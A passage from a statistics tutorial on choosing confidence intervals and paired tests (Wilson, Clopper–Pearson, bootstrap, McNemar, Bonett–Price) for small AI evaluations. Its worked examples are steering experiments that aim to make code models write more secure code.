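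Edwin Wilson's interval, published in 1927, considers each possible true rate $p$ in turn and uses the variation that $p$ itself would produce. It keeps every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

This is a quadratic inequality in $p$, and solving it gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

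For 15 safe labels out of 18, the Wilson interval is 0.61 to 0.94. Its midpoint is 0.77, lower than the observed rate of 0.83. The midpoint equals the safe rate after adding $z^2 \approx 3.84$ labels to the data, half safe and half vulnerable. This shift towards one half is large with 18 labels and negligible with several thousand.

A simpler method, called the Agresti–Coull or adjusted Wilson interval, adds two safe and two vulnerable labels and then applies the textbook formula. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) compared different numbers of added labels for every sample size from 1 to 1,000 and found that a total of four worked best for a 95% interval.

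The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which 15 or more safe completions would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which 15 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Over repeated samples, the interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

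A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes about the safe rate before seeing the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after $k$ safe labels out of $n$ the updated distribution is

$$p \mid k \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

A uniform prior adds 1 to the safe count and 1 to the unsafe count, so 15 safe results out of 18 give the posterior Beta(16, 4). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to its 97.5% point. If the researcher accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval. The Jeffreys interval, a common variant, adds ½ to each count instead of 1.

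| Method | Baseline arm, 6 of 18 | Layer 23 arm, 15 of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.11–0.56 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Wald | 0.12–0.55 | 0.66–1.01 |
| Wilson | 0.16–0.56 | 0.61–0.94 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.16–0.56 | 0.60–0.95 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.13–0.59 | 0.59–0.96 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.16–0.57 | 0.60–0.94 |

The last four methods agree to within about three percentage points. Choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first two, especially for the steered arm, whose rate is closer to 1. All of the intervals are wide. Based on these 18 prompts alone, the steered model's true safe rate could be anywhere from about 60% to about 95%.

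Wilson intervals are also less work than a bootstrap. In Python, the SciPy library calculates one in a single line:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

binomtest(k=15, n=18).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
```

### When every label is the same

The bootstrap fails when all the labels agree. In Yan and Yao's study, CodeQL found no vulnerabilities in any of the 51 completions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote with steering for the unsafe deserialisation tasks. Every resample of these 51 "safe" labels is 100% safe, so the bootstrap interval for the vulnerability rate is 0% to 0%, however many resamples the researcher draws. The Wald interval is also 0% to 0%, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero.

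But 51 clean completions, like a spot-check that finds no mistakes, can't show that the true rate is zero. With no vulnerable completions, the upper end of the Wilson interval simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{51+3.84} = 0.070$$

The data are therefore compatible with a vulnerability rate of up to 7%. Clopper–Pearson also gives 7.0%, and the Beta interval gives 6.8%. The one-sided bound used earlier for spot-checks would give 5.7%, because it puts all of the 5% risk of error at the upper end instead of splitting it between both ends. Yan and Yao chose their steering settings on these same tasks, and none of these limits accounts for that.

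If steering had made all 18 of Phi-1.5's completions safe, the bootstrap interval would have been 1.00 to 1.00 and the Wilson interval 0.82 to 1.00. The better steering works, the more likely it is that every completion will be safe. With a true safe rate of 0.95, about 40% of experiments with 18 prompts would have no vulnerable completions, and a researcher using the bootstrap would report a perfect score with no visible error bar.

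Error bars do collapse in practice. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated intervals for language models on a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and some of the Wald and bootstrap intervals had zero width. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval for large samples.

### Measuring coverage

For a small sample, coverage can be calculated exactly. With 18 prompts, there are only 19 possible results, from 0 safe completions to 18. Each result $k$ leads to an interval from $L(k)$ to $U(k)$. The coverage at a true rate $p$ is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain $p$:

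$$C(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{18} P(K = k \mid p)\;\mathbf{1}\{L(k) \le p \le U(k)\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the interval contains $p$ and 0 if it doesn't. This formula gives the following coverage for 95% intervals with 18 prompts, assuming enough resamples to remove the simulation noise:

| True safe rate | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 88% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 97% |
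| 0.95 | 59% | 94% |

At a true rate of 0.90, the whole difference between the two methods comes from experiments in which all 18 completions are safe. This happens 15% of the time, and the bootstrap interval then misses the true rate. As the true rate approaches 1, all the completions are safe in nearly every experiment, so the bootstrap's coverage falls toward zero. Wang, Yu and Zhang point out that this happens at any sample size. A larger sample only limits the problem to rates closer to 0 or 1.

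Three simulation studies have tested these methods more widely. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They used 10,000 bootstrap resamples per dataset and repeated the simulation five times. On small datasets, the bootstrap and Wald intervals covered the true rate much less often than intended. With 100 items, the 95% Wald interval still covered it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size.

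The simulation slightly favours the Beta interval because it drew true rates from the uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Beta interval still generally did at least as well as the Wald interval. Wilson's interval doesn't assume a prior, so its good result is harder to attribute to the simulation's design.

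Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods while choosing the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. For yes-or-no data, he simulated 12 true rates between 0.02 and 0.98. He also drew small random samples from the results of real benchmarks, treating the average over the full benchmark as the true rate. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for samples of 15, 30 and 100 items:

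| Method | Simulated, 15 | Simulated, 30 | Simulated, 100 | Real, 15 | Real, 30 | Real, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| BCa bootstrap | 67.8% | 79.2% | 92.9% | 83.2% | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 59.8% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 85.6% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 71.4% | 82.2% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 91.8% | 95.5% |
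| Smoothed bootstrap | 72.2% | 83.6% | 94.2% | 87.6% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 96.2% |

With 15 simulated items, percentile bootstrap intervals missed the true rate 31% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Their coverage fell to 17% in the worst scenario, while Wilson intervals never had coverage below 91%. Wilson intervals were about 14% wider on average, a small increase given their better coverage.

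The bootstrap did better on the real benchmarks, probably because fewer of their rates were near 0 or 1. Seven of the 12 simulated rates were at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, where the bootstrap does worst. The real-benchmark figures are a better guide for rates like Dubovikov's. Based on them, an interval like his probably misses the true rate 10% to 15% of the time, which agrees with the exact calculation for true rates of 0.35 and 0.80. The Phi-1.5 results still have some value, but the error bars on the chart are less reliable than their "95%" label implies.

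Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Below 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics, and the Phi-1.5 evaluation is only just large enough to meet that minimum.

More elaborate bootstraps do not solve the problem. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. The studentised bootstrap divides each resample's deviation by its own standard error. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the labels random weights instead of resampling them, but any weighted average of 18 ones is still one. The smoothed bootstrap was the best of these on small samples, but with 15 simulated items its interval contained the true rate only 72% of the time.

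Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied the high rates that good classifiers achieve, with samples of 10 to 250 items. At a true rate of 0.95, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 66% with 20 items and 38% with 10. Samples with no errors account for nearly all of these misses, since they make up 36% of samples of 20 and 60% of samples of 10. In most misses, the whole interval was above the true rate, which in a steering study would mean overstating how safe the steered model is.

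Anglin also tested a simple fix: adding one success and one failure to the data before resampling. This kept coverage at or near 95% for every sample size and rate she tested. For the layer 23 arm, the researcher would resample 20 labels, 16 of them safe, and get an interval of 0.60 to 0.95, close to Wilson's. If all 18 completions had been safe, the interval would be 0.85 to 1.00, whereas without the fix it would have no width.

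Coverage depends on how the correction is made. When Anglin added two of each label instead of one, coverage sometimes fell to 25% on samples of fewer than 50 items with high true rates, because the intervals were too low. Wang, Yu and Zhang tried a different correction, which pulls the rate towards one half before resampling and again within every resample. With 30 items and 10,000 resamples, their 95% interval covered the true rate 78% of the time on average. Raising the confidence level to 99% lowered average coverage to 74%, because the pull gets stronger as the level rises.

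Wilson's interval can also have low coverage. Its lowest in Anglin's simulations was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 0.95. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) recommends a modified Clopper–Pearson interval when the researcher has good reason to expect a rate near 0 or 1, and Wilson's for rates nearer one half. A researcher who needs guaranteed coverage can use the standard Clopper–Pearson interval, which averaged 97.6% coverage in Arawjo's simulations and was about 10% wider than Wilson's.

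### Where the bootstrap is still useful

These results concern a single rate computed from independent labels. The best reason to use the bootstrap is that it also works for metrics and data that have no convenient formula for a confidence interval.

Yan and Yao's metric $C(1-V)$ multiplies the correctness rate by the share of outputs without a vulnerability. Wilson's formula gives an interval for each of the two rates but not for their product. A bootstrap can give one for the product by resampling outputs with both their labels and recalculating the product each time. Keeping the labels together preserves any tendency for safe outputs to be broken or for correct ones to be vulnerable.

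The bootstrap can still fail here. On the deserialisation tasks, the steered model's vulnerability rate was zero, so it would be zero in every resample, and the interval for the product would reflect only the uncertainty about correctness. If the researcher wants the share of outputs that are both safe and correct, each output gets a single yes-or-no label, and Wilson's interval works again.

Anglin, like Bowyer and colleagues, tested confidence intervals for F1, a metric that combines the share of flagged items that are true cases with the share of true cases that get flagged. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was too low in both studies. In Anglin's simulations, where one item in ten was a true case, coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 items. Adding one item to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label before resampling brought coverage close to 95% in almost every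 setting. Bowyer and colleagues used a Bayesian method that also starts with one extra item in each combination, and it did similarly well.

The same methods would suit $C(1-V)$, whose four combinations pair safe or vulnerable with correct or incorrect. So even for composite metrics, a small study needs a better method than the ordinary percentile bootstrap.

There is a stronger reason to use the bootstrap when the data come in groups. Lu and colleagues took 30 outputs from each of 200 prompts. Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so these 6,000 outputs carry less information than 6,000 from different prompts. A Wilson interval from all 6,000 labels would be too narrow. A bootstrap can instead resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's outputs together.

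Resampling the wrong unit can distort a confidence interval more than choosing the wrong formula. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AI agents that operate phone apps. Its benchmark has task templates, several configurations of each template, and repeated attempts at each configuration. In a simulation based on real results, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 17% of the time when only the attempts were resampled. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the templates raised it to 95%.

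D'Oro and colleagues still use Wilson intervals for the success rate on a single configuration. With three attempts, the Wald interval's coverage was 25%, while Wilson's was close to 95%. Wilson's interval therefore suits a handful of independent yes-or-no results, while the bootstrap suits an average over many groups.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, reports both Wilson intervals and intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of trials. The bootstrap intervals for individual models were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals, and the one for all models together was 7.6 times as wide. The study's figures show the wider interval wherever the two differ.

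Dubovikov's data have no groups of this kind because they contain only one completion per prompt. Some of his prompts share a programming language, but 18 prompts across five languages are too few to estimate how much that matters.

### What to report

The label on Dubovikov's chart, "95% bootstrap CI", doesn't specify the type of bootstrap, the number of resamples or what was resampled. The post doesn't give the counts either. The inferred counts, 6 and 15 of 18, assume one completion per prompt. If he generated several per prompt and resampled individual completions, the intervals would be too narrow.

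The counts are the most useful detail, because they let readers calculate whichever interval they prefer. A full statement for the steered arm could be as short as this:

The judge labelled 15 of the 18 completions generated with steering at layer 23 as safe (0.83, 95% Wilson interval 0.61 to 0.94). Each of the 18 prompts had one completion. The author wrote the prompts, and some of them hint at vulnerable code.

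A researcher who uses a bootstrap should also report its type, the unit resampled and the number of resamples. When all the labels are the same, an upper limit such as "0 of 51, at most 7%" is more informative than a rate without an error bar.

The final sentence of the example matters because a confidence interval estimates the safe rate for a larger set of prompts than the ones tested. All of these methods treat the tested prompts as a random sample from that set, but Dubovikov wrote his 18 specifically for the test. The interval is best read as applying to other prompts he might have written in the same way, with a similar mix of languages and hints. It does not apply to the requests that programmers send to a coding assistant, where hints at vulnerable code may be much rarer or more common. To estimate the safe rate for those requests, a researcher would have to sample from them.

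An interval can also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. D'Oro and colleagues distinguish how reliably a system solves one particular problem from how well it does across problems. If Phi-1.5 always picks its most likely next token, a second run on the same 18 prompts will give the same completions, so the safe rate on those prompts has no sampling uncertainty. If the model picks tokens at random, the rate will vary between runs, but usually by less than the Wilson interval suggests, because the interval also allows for different prompts. Measuring the variation between runs would take several completions per prompt.

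To learn how steering works on new prompts, the researcher needs more prompts rather than more completions of the same ones. The number needed rises quickly with the precision required. Anglin calculates that, for a true rate of 0.85, a 95% Agresti–Coull interval requires 51 independent items for a margin of 10 percentage points either side, and 199 for a margin of five.

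## Comparing steered and unsteered output

Measuring the effect of steering on Phi-1.5 requires comparing its safe rate of 0.83 with steering to its safe rate without it. The difference between the two rates needs its own confidence interval, separate from each arm's. The calculation can compare the arms prompt by prompt, since both completed the same 18 prompts.

Let $y_i^0$ and $y_i^1$ be the labels for prompt $i$ without and with steering, where 1 means safe. The difference for that prompt is

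$$D_i = y_i^1 - y_i^0$$

Each difference is 1 if a vulnerable completion became safe under steering, −1 if a safe one became vulnerable, and 0 if the label stayed the same. The gain is the average of the 18 differences.

Some prompts invite SQL injection much more than others. One that asks for query parameters may produce safe code in both arms, and one that asks for a direct query may produce vulnerable code in both. This variation widens the interval around each arm's rate, but it cancels when each prompt serves as its own comparison:

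$$\text{Var}(S_1 - S_0) = \text{Var}(S_1) + \text{Var}(S_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(S_1, S_0)$$

When the same prompts tend to be safe in both arms, the covariance is positive and the gain is easier to measure. Bowyer and colleagues expect this in most comparisons between models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. They note that a negative covariance would make the gain harder to measure.

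### Why overlapping error bars don't settle it

A common shortcut is to look at a chart and check whether the two arms' error bars overlap. A 95% bar extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, so two bars separate only when

$$S_1 - S_0 > 1.96\,(SE_0 + SE_1)$$

The gain from steering is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error. If the steered and unsteered arms are independent and have equal standard errors, this happens when the gain exceeds 2.77 times one arm's standard error, but the arms' 95% error bars overlap until it exceeds 3.92 times. Positive covariance between the arms lowers the threshold for significance further and leaves the bars unchanged.

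Separated bars are therefore good evidence of a difference, at least for a single planned comparison, but overlapping bars don't settle whether there is one. For example, suppose 6 of 18 baseline completions are safe, compared with 12 of 18 steered completions. The Wilson intervals are 0.16 to 0.56 and 0.44 to 0.84, which overlap. The chart would look the same whether steering fixed six prompts and broke none, or fixed all twelve vulnerable prompts and broke all six safe ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 3% of the time in the first case and 24% of the time in the second.

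The intervals for Dubovikov's two arms don't overlap, so the shortcut of checking for overlap gives a reasonable answer for his study, but it doesn't show how large the gain might be.

### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

A discordant pair is a prompt whose label differs between the two arms. Let $b$ be the number of gains, where a vulnerable completion became safe, and $c$ the number of losses, where a safe one became vulnerable. The safe rate changes by $(b-c)/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts.

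The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on these counts in 1947. If steering has no average effect, a discordant pair is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often $b+c$ tosses would come out at least as unevenly as the observed split:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so it also covers the case where steering makes the code worse. If gains and losses are equal, $p$ is 1.

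The formula leaves out prompts that kept the same label, because they carry no information about the direction of the change. They do affect its size, because they count toward the total number of prompts. Nine gains and no losses give the same $p$ among 18 prompts as among 1,800, but the safe rate rises by 0.50 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

Dubovikov's post gives a safe rate for each arm but not the paired labels. The totals still narrow the possibilities. Twelve baseline completions were vulnerable, so there can be at most 12 gains. Only three steered completions were vulnerable, so there can be at most three losses. Gains must exceed losses by nine, which leaves four cases:

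| Gains | Losses | Safe in both arms | Vulnerable in both arms | Exact two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.035 |

All four are below 0.05. The first two are also the most plausible. If the labels in the two arms were unrelated, we would expect one loss, with a 75% chance of one or none. Prompts that tend to be safe in both arms would make losses even rarer. A list of the 18 prompts with both labels would show the actual number of losses, and it would take up less space than the chart.

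A small $p$ doesn't prove that steering changed the label for any particular prompt. Some labels will change between two unsteered runs if the model picks tokens at random or the judge is inconsistent. The test allows for these changes because they should produce about as many gains as losses, but it can't allow for a judge that is more lenient towards steered code.

The exact test is conservative when discordant pairs are rare. Five gains and no losses give $p = 0.063$, so a study needs at least six discordant pairs to reach 0.05. In Arawjo's simulations of 20 items with no true difference, the exact test gave a false positive 0.3% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. Arawjo recommends the mid-$p$ version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate in the same simulations was 0.9%, and across all sample sizes it detected 33% of true differences,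 compared with 28% for the exact test. For Phi-1.5, the mid-$p$ would be between 0.002 and 0.021.

### An interval for the gain

A $p$-value doesn't show whether a gain is 20 percentage points or 70, so the comparison also needs a confidence interval. One option is the paired bootstrap, which resamples prompts and keeps both labels of each prompt together. Resampling the two arms separately would ignore the pairing.

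Like the bootstrap for a single rate, the paired bootstrap can't produce an outcome that the sample lacks. With nine gains and no losses, no resample contains a loss, and the interval for the gain is 0.28 to 0.72. If no prompt's label changed, the interval would be zero to zero.

Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed a simple correction in 2012. It adds one gain and one loss to the data before calculating the interval:

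$$\tilde b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

$$(\tilde b - \tilde c) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b + \tilde c - (\tilde b - \tilde c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For nine gains and no losses, $\tilde b$ is 10/20 and $\tilde c$ is 1/20, so the interval is centred on 0.45 and runs from 0.19 to 0.71. With 12 gains and three losses, it runs from 0.10 to 0.80. The data therefore support a net gain in every case, but its size is uncertain and could be 20 points or 70.

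Arawjo compared methods for paired yes-or-no data in simulations and on samples from real benchmarks. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for samples of 15, 30 and 100 items:

| Method | Simulated, 15 | Simulated, 30 | Simulated, 100 | Real, 15 | Real, 30 | Real, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 70.3% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
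| Paired Bayesian | 98.6% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

In many of the simulated cases, nearly all the disagreements go one way. These cases are hard for the bootstrap, but a successful steering experiment produces similar data. The Bonett–Price interval is conservative when there are few items. In the simulations, it was about 40% wider than the bootstrap interval on average, and its coverage was at least 90% in every setting.

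The Bayesian method in the table comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who model the two arms' labels as correlated and estimate the correlation from the data. In their simulations, it was the only method that both accounted for the pairing and kept its coverage on small samples. They compared it with the bootstrap and the textbook normal approximation, but not with Bonett–Price. Arawjo found that the Bayesian method and Bonett–Price performed similarly on average, but preferred Bonett–Price because its worst case was better and the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Either would do for 18 prompts, and Bonett–Price can be computed with just a calculator.

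### Testing several layers

Dubovikov evaluated steering at three layers, and the headline figure comes from layer 23. If steering had no effect at any layer, three independent tests would still have a 14% chance ($1 - 0.95^3$) of producing at least one $p$ below 0.05.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests. At layer 23, this gives 0.012, 0.035, 0.067 and 0.105 if steering caused zero, one, two or three losses, respectively, so the result stays below 0.05 only if steering caused at most one loss. The correction is somewhat too strict here because the three layers share prompts and a baseline, so their results tend to be correlated.

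Intervals need a similar adjustment. The Šidák correction raises the confidence level of each interval so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values. For three comparisons the level is 98.3%, and the Bonett–Price interval for layer 23 becomes 0.14 to 0.76 with no losses and 0.02 to 0.88 with three losses. The interval with three losses just excludes zero, although the corrected $p$-value for the same case is 0.105. The exact test is more conservative than the interval, and a conclusion that depends on which is used is not firm.

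If Dubovikov had committed to layer 23 before looking at the evaluation results, he would have needed no correction. He could have chosen a layer in advance because his earlier experiment on the extraction prompts had measured how much each layer influenced the choice of token.

Corrections can also change whether a result is significant in larger studies. For each model, Lu and colleagues compared an unsteered baseline and four ways of making the steering vector, which gives ten pairs of conditions. They used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest $p$-value by ten, the next by nine, and so on. For Qwen2.5-Coder, steering raised the share of outputs that were both secure and valid by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.1. The interval excludes zero, but the gain was not significant after the correction. The gain in the secure rate alone was significant for all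 five models.

### Twenty items and eight prompts

Arawjo demonstrates what happens when a researcher makes many paired comparisons on a small sample. He wrote eight prompts asking gemma3:1b, a small Google model, to classify customer-support tickets, and ran all eight on 120 tickets. He then drew 5,000 random samples of 20 tickets and compared the conclusions he would have drawn from each with the results for all 120.

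A researcher who chose the highest-scoring prompt would have picked a suboptimal one 43% of the time. Checking whether standard-error bars overlapped would not have helped, because they did overlap in 99.9% of samples.

Eight prompts make 28 pairs to compare. The 95% intervals for the paired differences contained the true difference in 88% of samples with the percentile bootstrap and 82% with the BCa bootstrap. When two prompts were truly tied, the BCa interval excluded zero 12% of the time.

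The bootstrap intervals were still unreliable after a Šidák correction for the 28 comparisons. Each interval had a confidence level of 99.8%, yet in about 90% of samples at least one of the 28 missed its true difference. This is probably partly because two prompts often differ on only a few of the 20 tickets, or only in one direction. If a sample contains no disagreements in one direction, its resamples contain none either, and a higher confidence level can't correct for that.

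Bonett–Price intervals with the same correction had at least one miss in only 0.6% of samples. However, they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples with 20 tickets, compared with 97% of samples with 80. The 97% may be too high, because large samples from a pool of 120 tickets share many tickets.

Dubovikov's study has only three comparisons with the baseline and a much larger effect, so it can reach a conclusion with 18 prompts. However, a difference of one or two safe completions between his three layers would be little evidence for ranking one above another.

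### Choosing the best setting

When a researcher tries several settings and reports the best, that setting usually did well partly because it is good and partly by chance on those prompts. Its measured safe rate therefore tends to be too high, and correcting the $p$-value doesn't change that rate.

Suppose steering at each of Dubovikov's three layers has a true safe rate of 0.75, which is an average of 13.5 safe completions out of 18. If the three results were independent, the best of them would average about 15, a safe rate of 0.83, which is the figure reported for layer 23. Neighbouring layers should succeed on many of the same prompts, so the real effect of picking the best layer is probably smaller, but it could still account for a few points of the gain.

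The problem grows with the number of settings. If 100 settings all had a true safe rate of 0.50 and their results on 51 prompts were independent, the highest observed rate would be about 0.68. A Wilson or Bonett–Price interval for the top-scoring setting wouldn't reveal this, because both formulas assume the researcher chose the setting without seeing the data.

The usual protection is to choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Splitting Dubovikov's 18 prompts in half would leave nine for the test. Those nine would probably show only four or five gains, too few for the exact McNemar test to reach 0.05. Writing a second set of prompts for tuning and keeping all 18 for the final evaluation would be better.

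Lu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing each model's layer without generating any code. They trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer to tell secure programs from insecure ones, and chose the layer whose classifiers worked best on languages and types of misuse that were not in the training data. They tried three strengths on the evaluation prompts, but used a strength of one unit for all five models in their main comparison.

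### How strong is the evidence for DuoSteer?

Yan and Yao checked DuoSteer, their method for steering towards safe and correct code, unusually thoroughly. They evaluated it on 70 questions about path traversal and 51 about each of the other four weaknesses. For their main results, they searched for the best settings on these same questions. They considered four values for the number of attention heads (the small components within a layer that DuoSteer modifies) and five for steering strength. DuoSteer has separate strengths for safety and correctness, so a full search would cover 100 combinations per weakness, even if both vectors used the same number of heads.

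They then repeated the selection on a held-out set of 100 pairs of safe and vulnerable code for each weakness. They also reran the original settings with random sampling instead of always taking the most likely next token. The table shows the gain in the joint score, the correctness rate times the safe rate, for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points:

| Weakness | Gain, settings chosen on test questions | 95% interval | One-sided $p$ | Gain, settings chosen on held-out pairs | Gain under sampling |
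|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −5.9 | −13.7 to 2.8 | 0.92 | −6.9 | +3.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | +38.4 | 24.5 to 52.2 | < 0.0001 | +35.2 | +47.9 |
| Code injection | +4.7 | −3.3 to 12.0 | 0.12 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Certificate validation | +17.2 | −1.9 to 37.1 | 0.04 | +11.0 | +22.2 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | +73.3 | 62.1 to 83.0 | < 0.0001 | +73.3 | +29.9 |

The $p$-values come from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of the questions. They are one-sided and measure only the evidence for an improvement, so path traversal, where the score fell, has a $p$ of 0.92. Because steering can also make code worse, a two-sided test is more appropriate. Doubling the $p$-value for certificate validation gives about 0.08, which is consistent with its interval including zero. Yan and Yao count three of the five gains as significant, but only two are significant under a two-sided test.

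The paper describes code injection as on the 5% boundary, but this refers to the vulnerability rate, for which the one-sided $p$ is 0.052. CodeQL flagged 26 of the 51 baseline outputs and 19 of the steered ones. If no outputs went from unflagged to flagged under steering, the exact McNemar $p$ would be 0.016. If three did and ten went the other way, it would be 0.092. As with Phi-1.5, the totals alone aren't enough to determine whether the difference is significant.

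Results for a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, were weaker. Its joint score rose for every weakness, but only the interval for cross-site scripting, 2.7 to 36.8, excluded zero. After a Bonferroni correction to the two-sided $p$-values for ten tests (two models and five weaknesses), only Llama's gains on cross-site scripting and deserialisation remain significant.

The paper's results table labels the intervals for the change in joint score as Wilson intervals, probably by mistake. Wilson's formula doesn't work for a product of two rates, and it only gives values between 0 and 1, while a change in joint score can be negative. For certificate validation, the interval's width implies a standard error of about 10 points. A gain of 17.2 points with that standard error gives a one-sided $p$ of 0.04, which is the reported value. The other intervals match their $p$-values about as well, so the intervals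 most likely come from the same paired bootstrap as the $p$-values.

With only 51 questions, those intervals may be too narrow. Counting the outputs that were both safe and correct would avoid the problem, because McNemar's test and the Bonett–Price interval would then apply.

In the held-out results, the gain on certificate validation fell from 17.2 to 11.0 points, and the gain on code injection fell from 4.7 to 0.9. The gain on deserialisation stayed at 73.3 because both procedures chose the same settings. Averaged over the five weaknesses, the gain fell from 25.5 to 22.7 points. Selection on the test questions therefore explains little of DuoSteer's average gain, but a good part of the smaller gains. If the held-out gain on certificate validation has a similar standard error of 10 points, it could easily be due to chance.

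Random sampling made a bigger difference on deserialisation. The steered model's joint score was 94.1 when it always took the most likely token and 39.6 when it sampled, a drop far too large to be noise on 51 questions. The baseline also fell, from 20.8 to 9.7, so the gain from steering shrank from 73.3 to 29.9 points but remained clearly positive. For the other four weaknesses the gain was larger under sampling, and the change on path traversal went from slightly negative to slightly positive. The sampled results are more relevant to users who plan to sample.

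### Several completions per prompt

All the formulas above assume that each prompt contributes one independent comparison. When a prompt has several completions, the within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures how much their labels resemble each other. It is 0 if completions of the same prompt are no more alike than those of different prompts, and 1 if they always have the same label. For $m$ prompts with $k$ completions each, the number of independent completions that would carry the same information about the safe rate is

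$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In the study by Lu and colleagues, $m$ is 200 and $k$ is 30. If $\rho$ were 0.5, a value assumed here for illustration, the 6,000 outputs would be worth

$$\frac{6000}{1 + 29 \times 0.5} = \frac{6000}{15.5} \approx 387$$

independent ones. At a safe rate of 77%, the margin of error would be about 4.2 percentage points, not the 1.1 that a formula for 6,000 independent labels gives. More completions would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed $m/\rho$, which is 400 here. Doubling the number of prompts would double it.

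The correlation may be higher than 0.5. Arawjo measured repeated runs of several models on standard benchmarks and found a median correlation of about 0.75 between runs on the same item. At that value, the 6,000 outputs would give about as much information as 264 independent ones.

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts should also keep each prompt's outputs from both arms together. Lu and colleagues did this within each of their 40 combinations of programming language and misuse, then resampled the attempts within each chosen prompt. Their interval for Llama's gain in the secure rate was 12.8 to 17.2 points, a margin of 2.2 points, compared with 4.2 for a single arm in the example above. Pairing probably accounts for much of the difference, because variation between prompts widens each arm's interval but largely cancels in the gain. Keeping the 40 combinations fixed also narrows the interval.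 With only five prompts in each combination, the bootstrap may make the interval slightly too narrow.

The significance tests averaged the difference between the steered and unsteered arms for each of the 200 prompts, then randomly reversed the signs of these averages 100,000 times. If steering had no effect, the observed gain should be typical of the gains these reversals produce. With one completion per prompt and yes-or-no labels, this sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test, which it naturally extends to repeated samples.

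### Prompts from the same template

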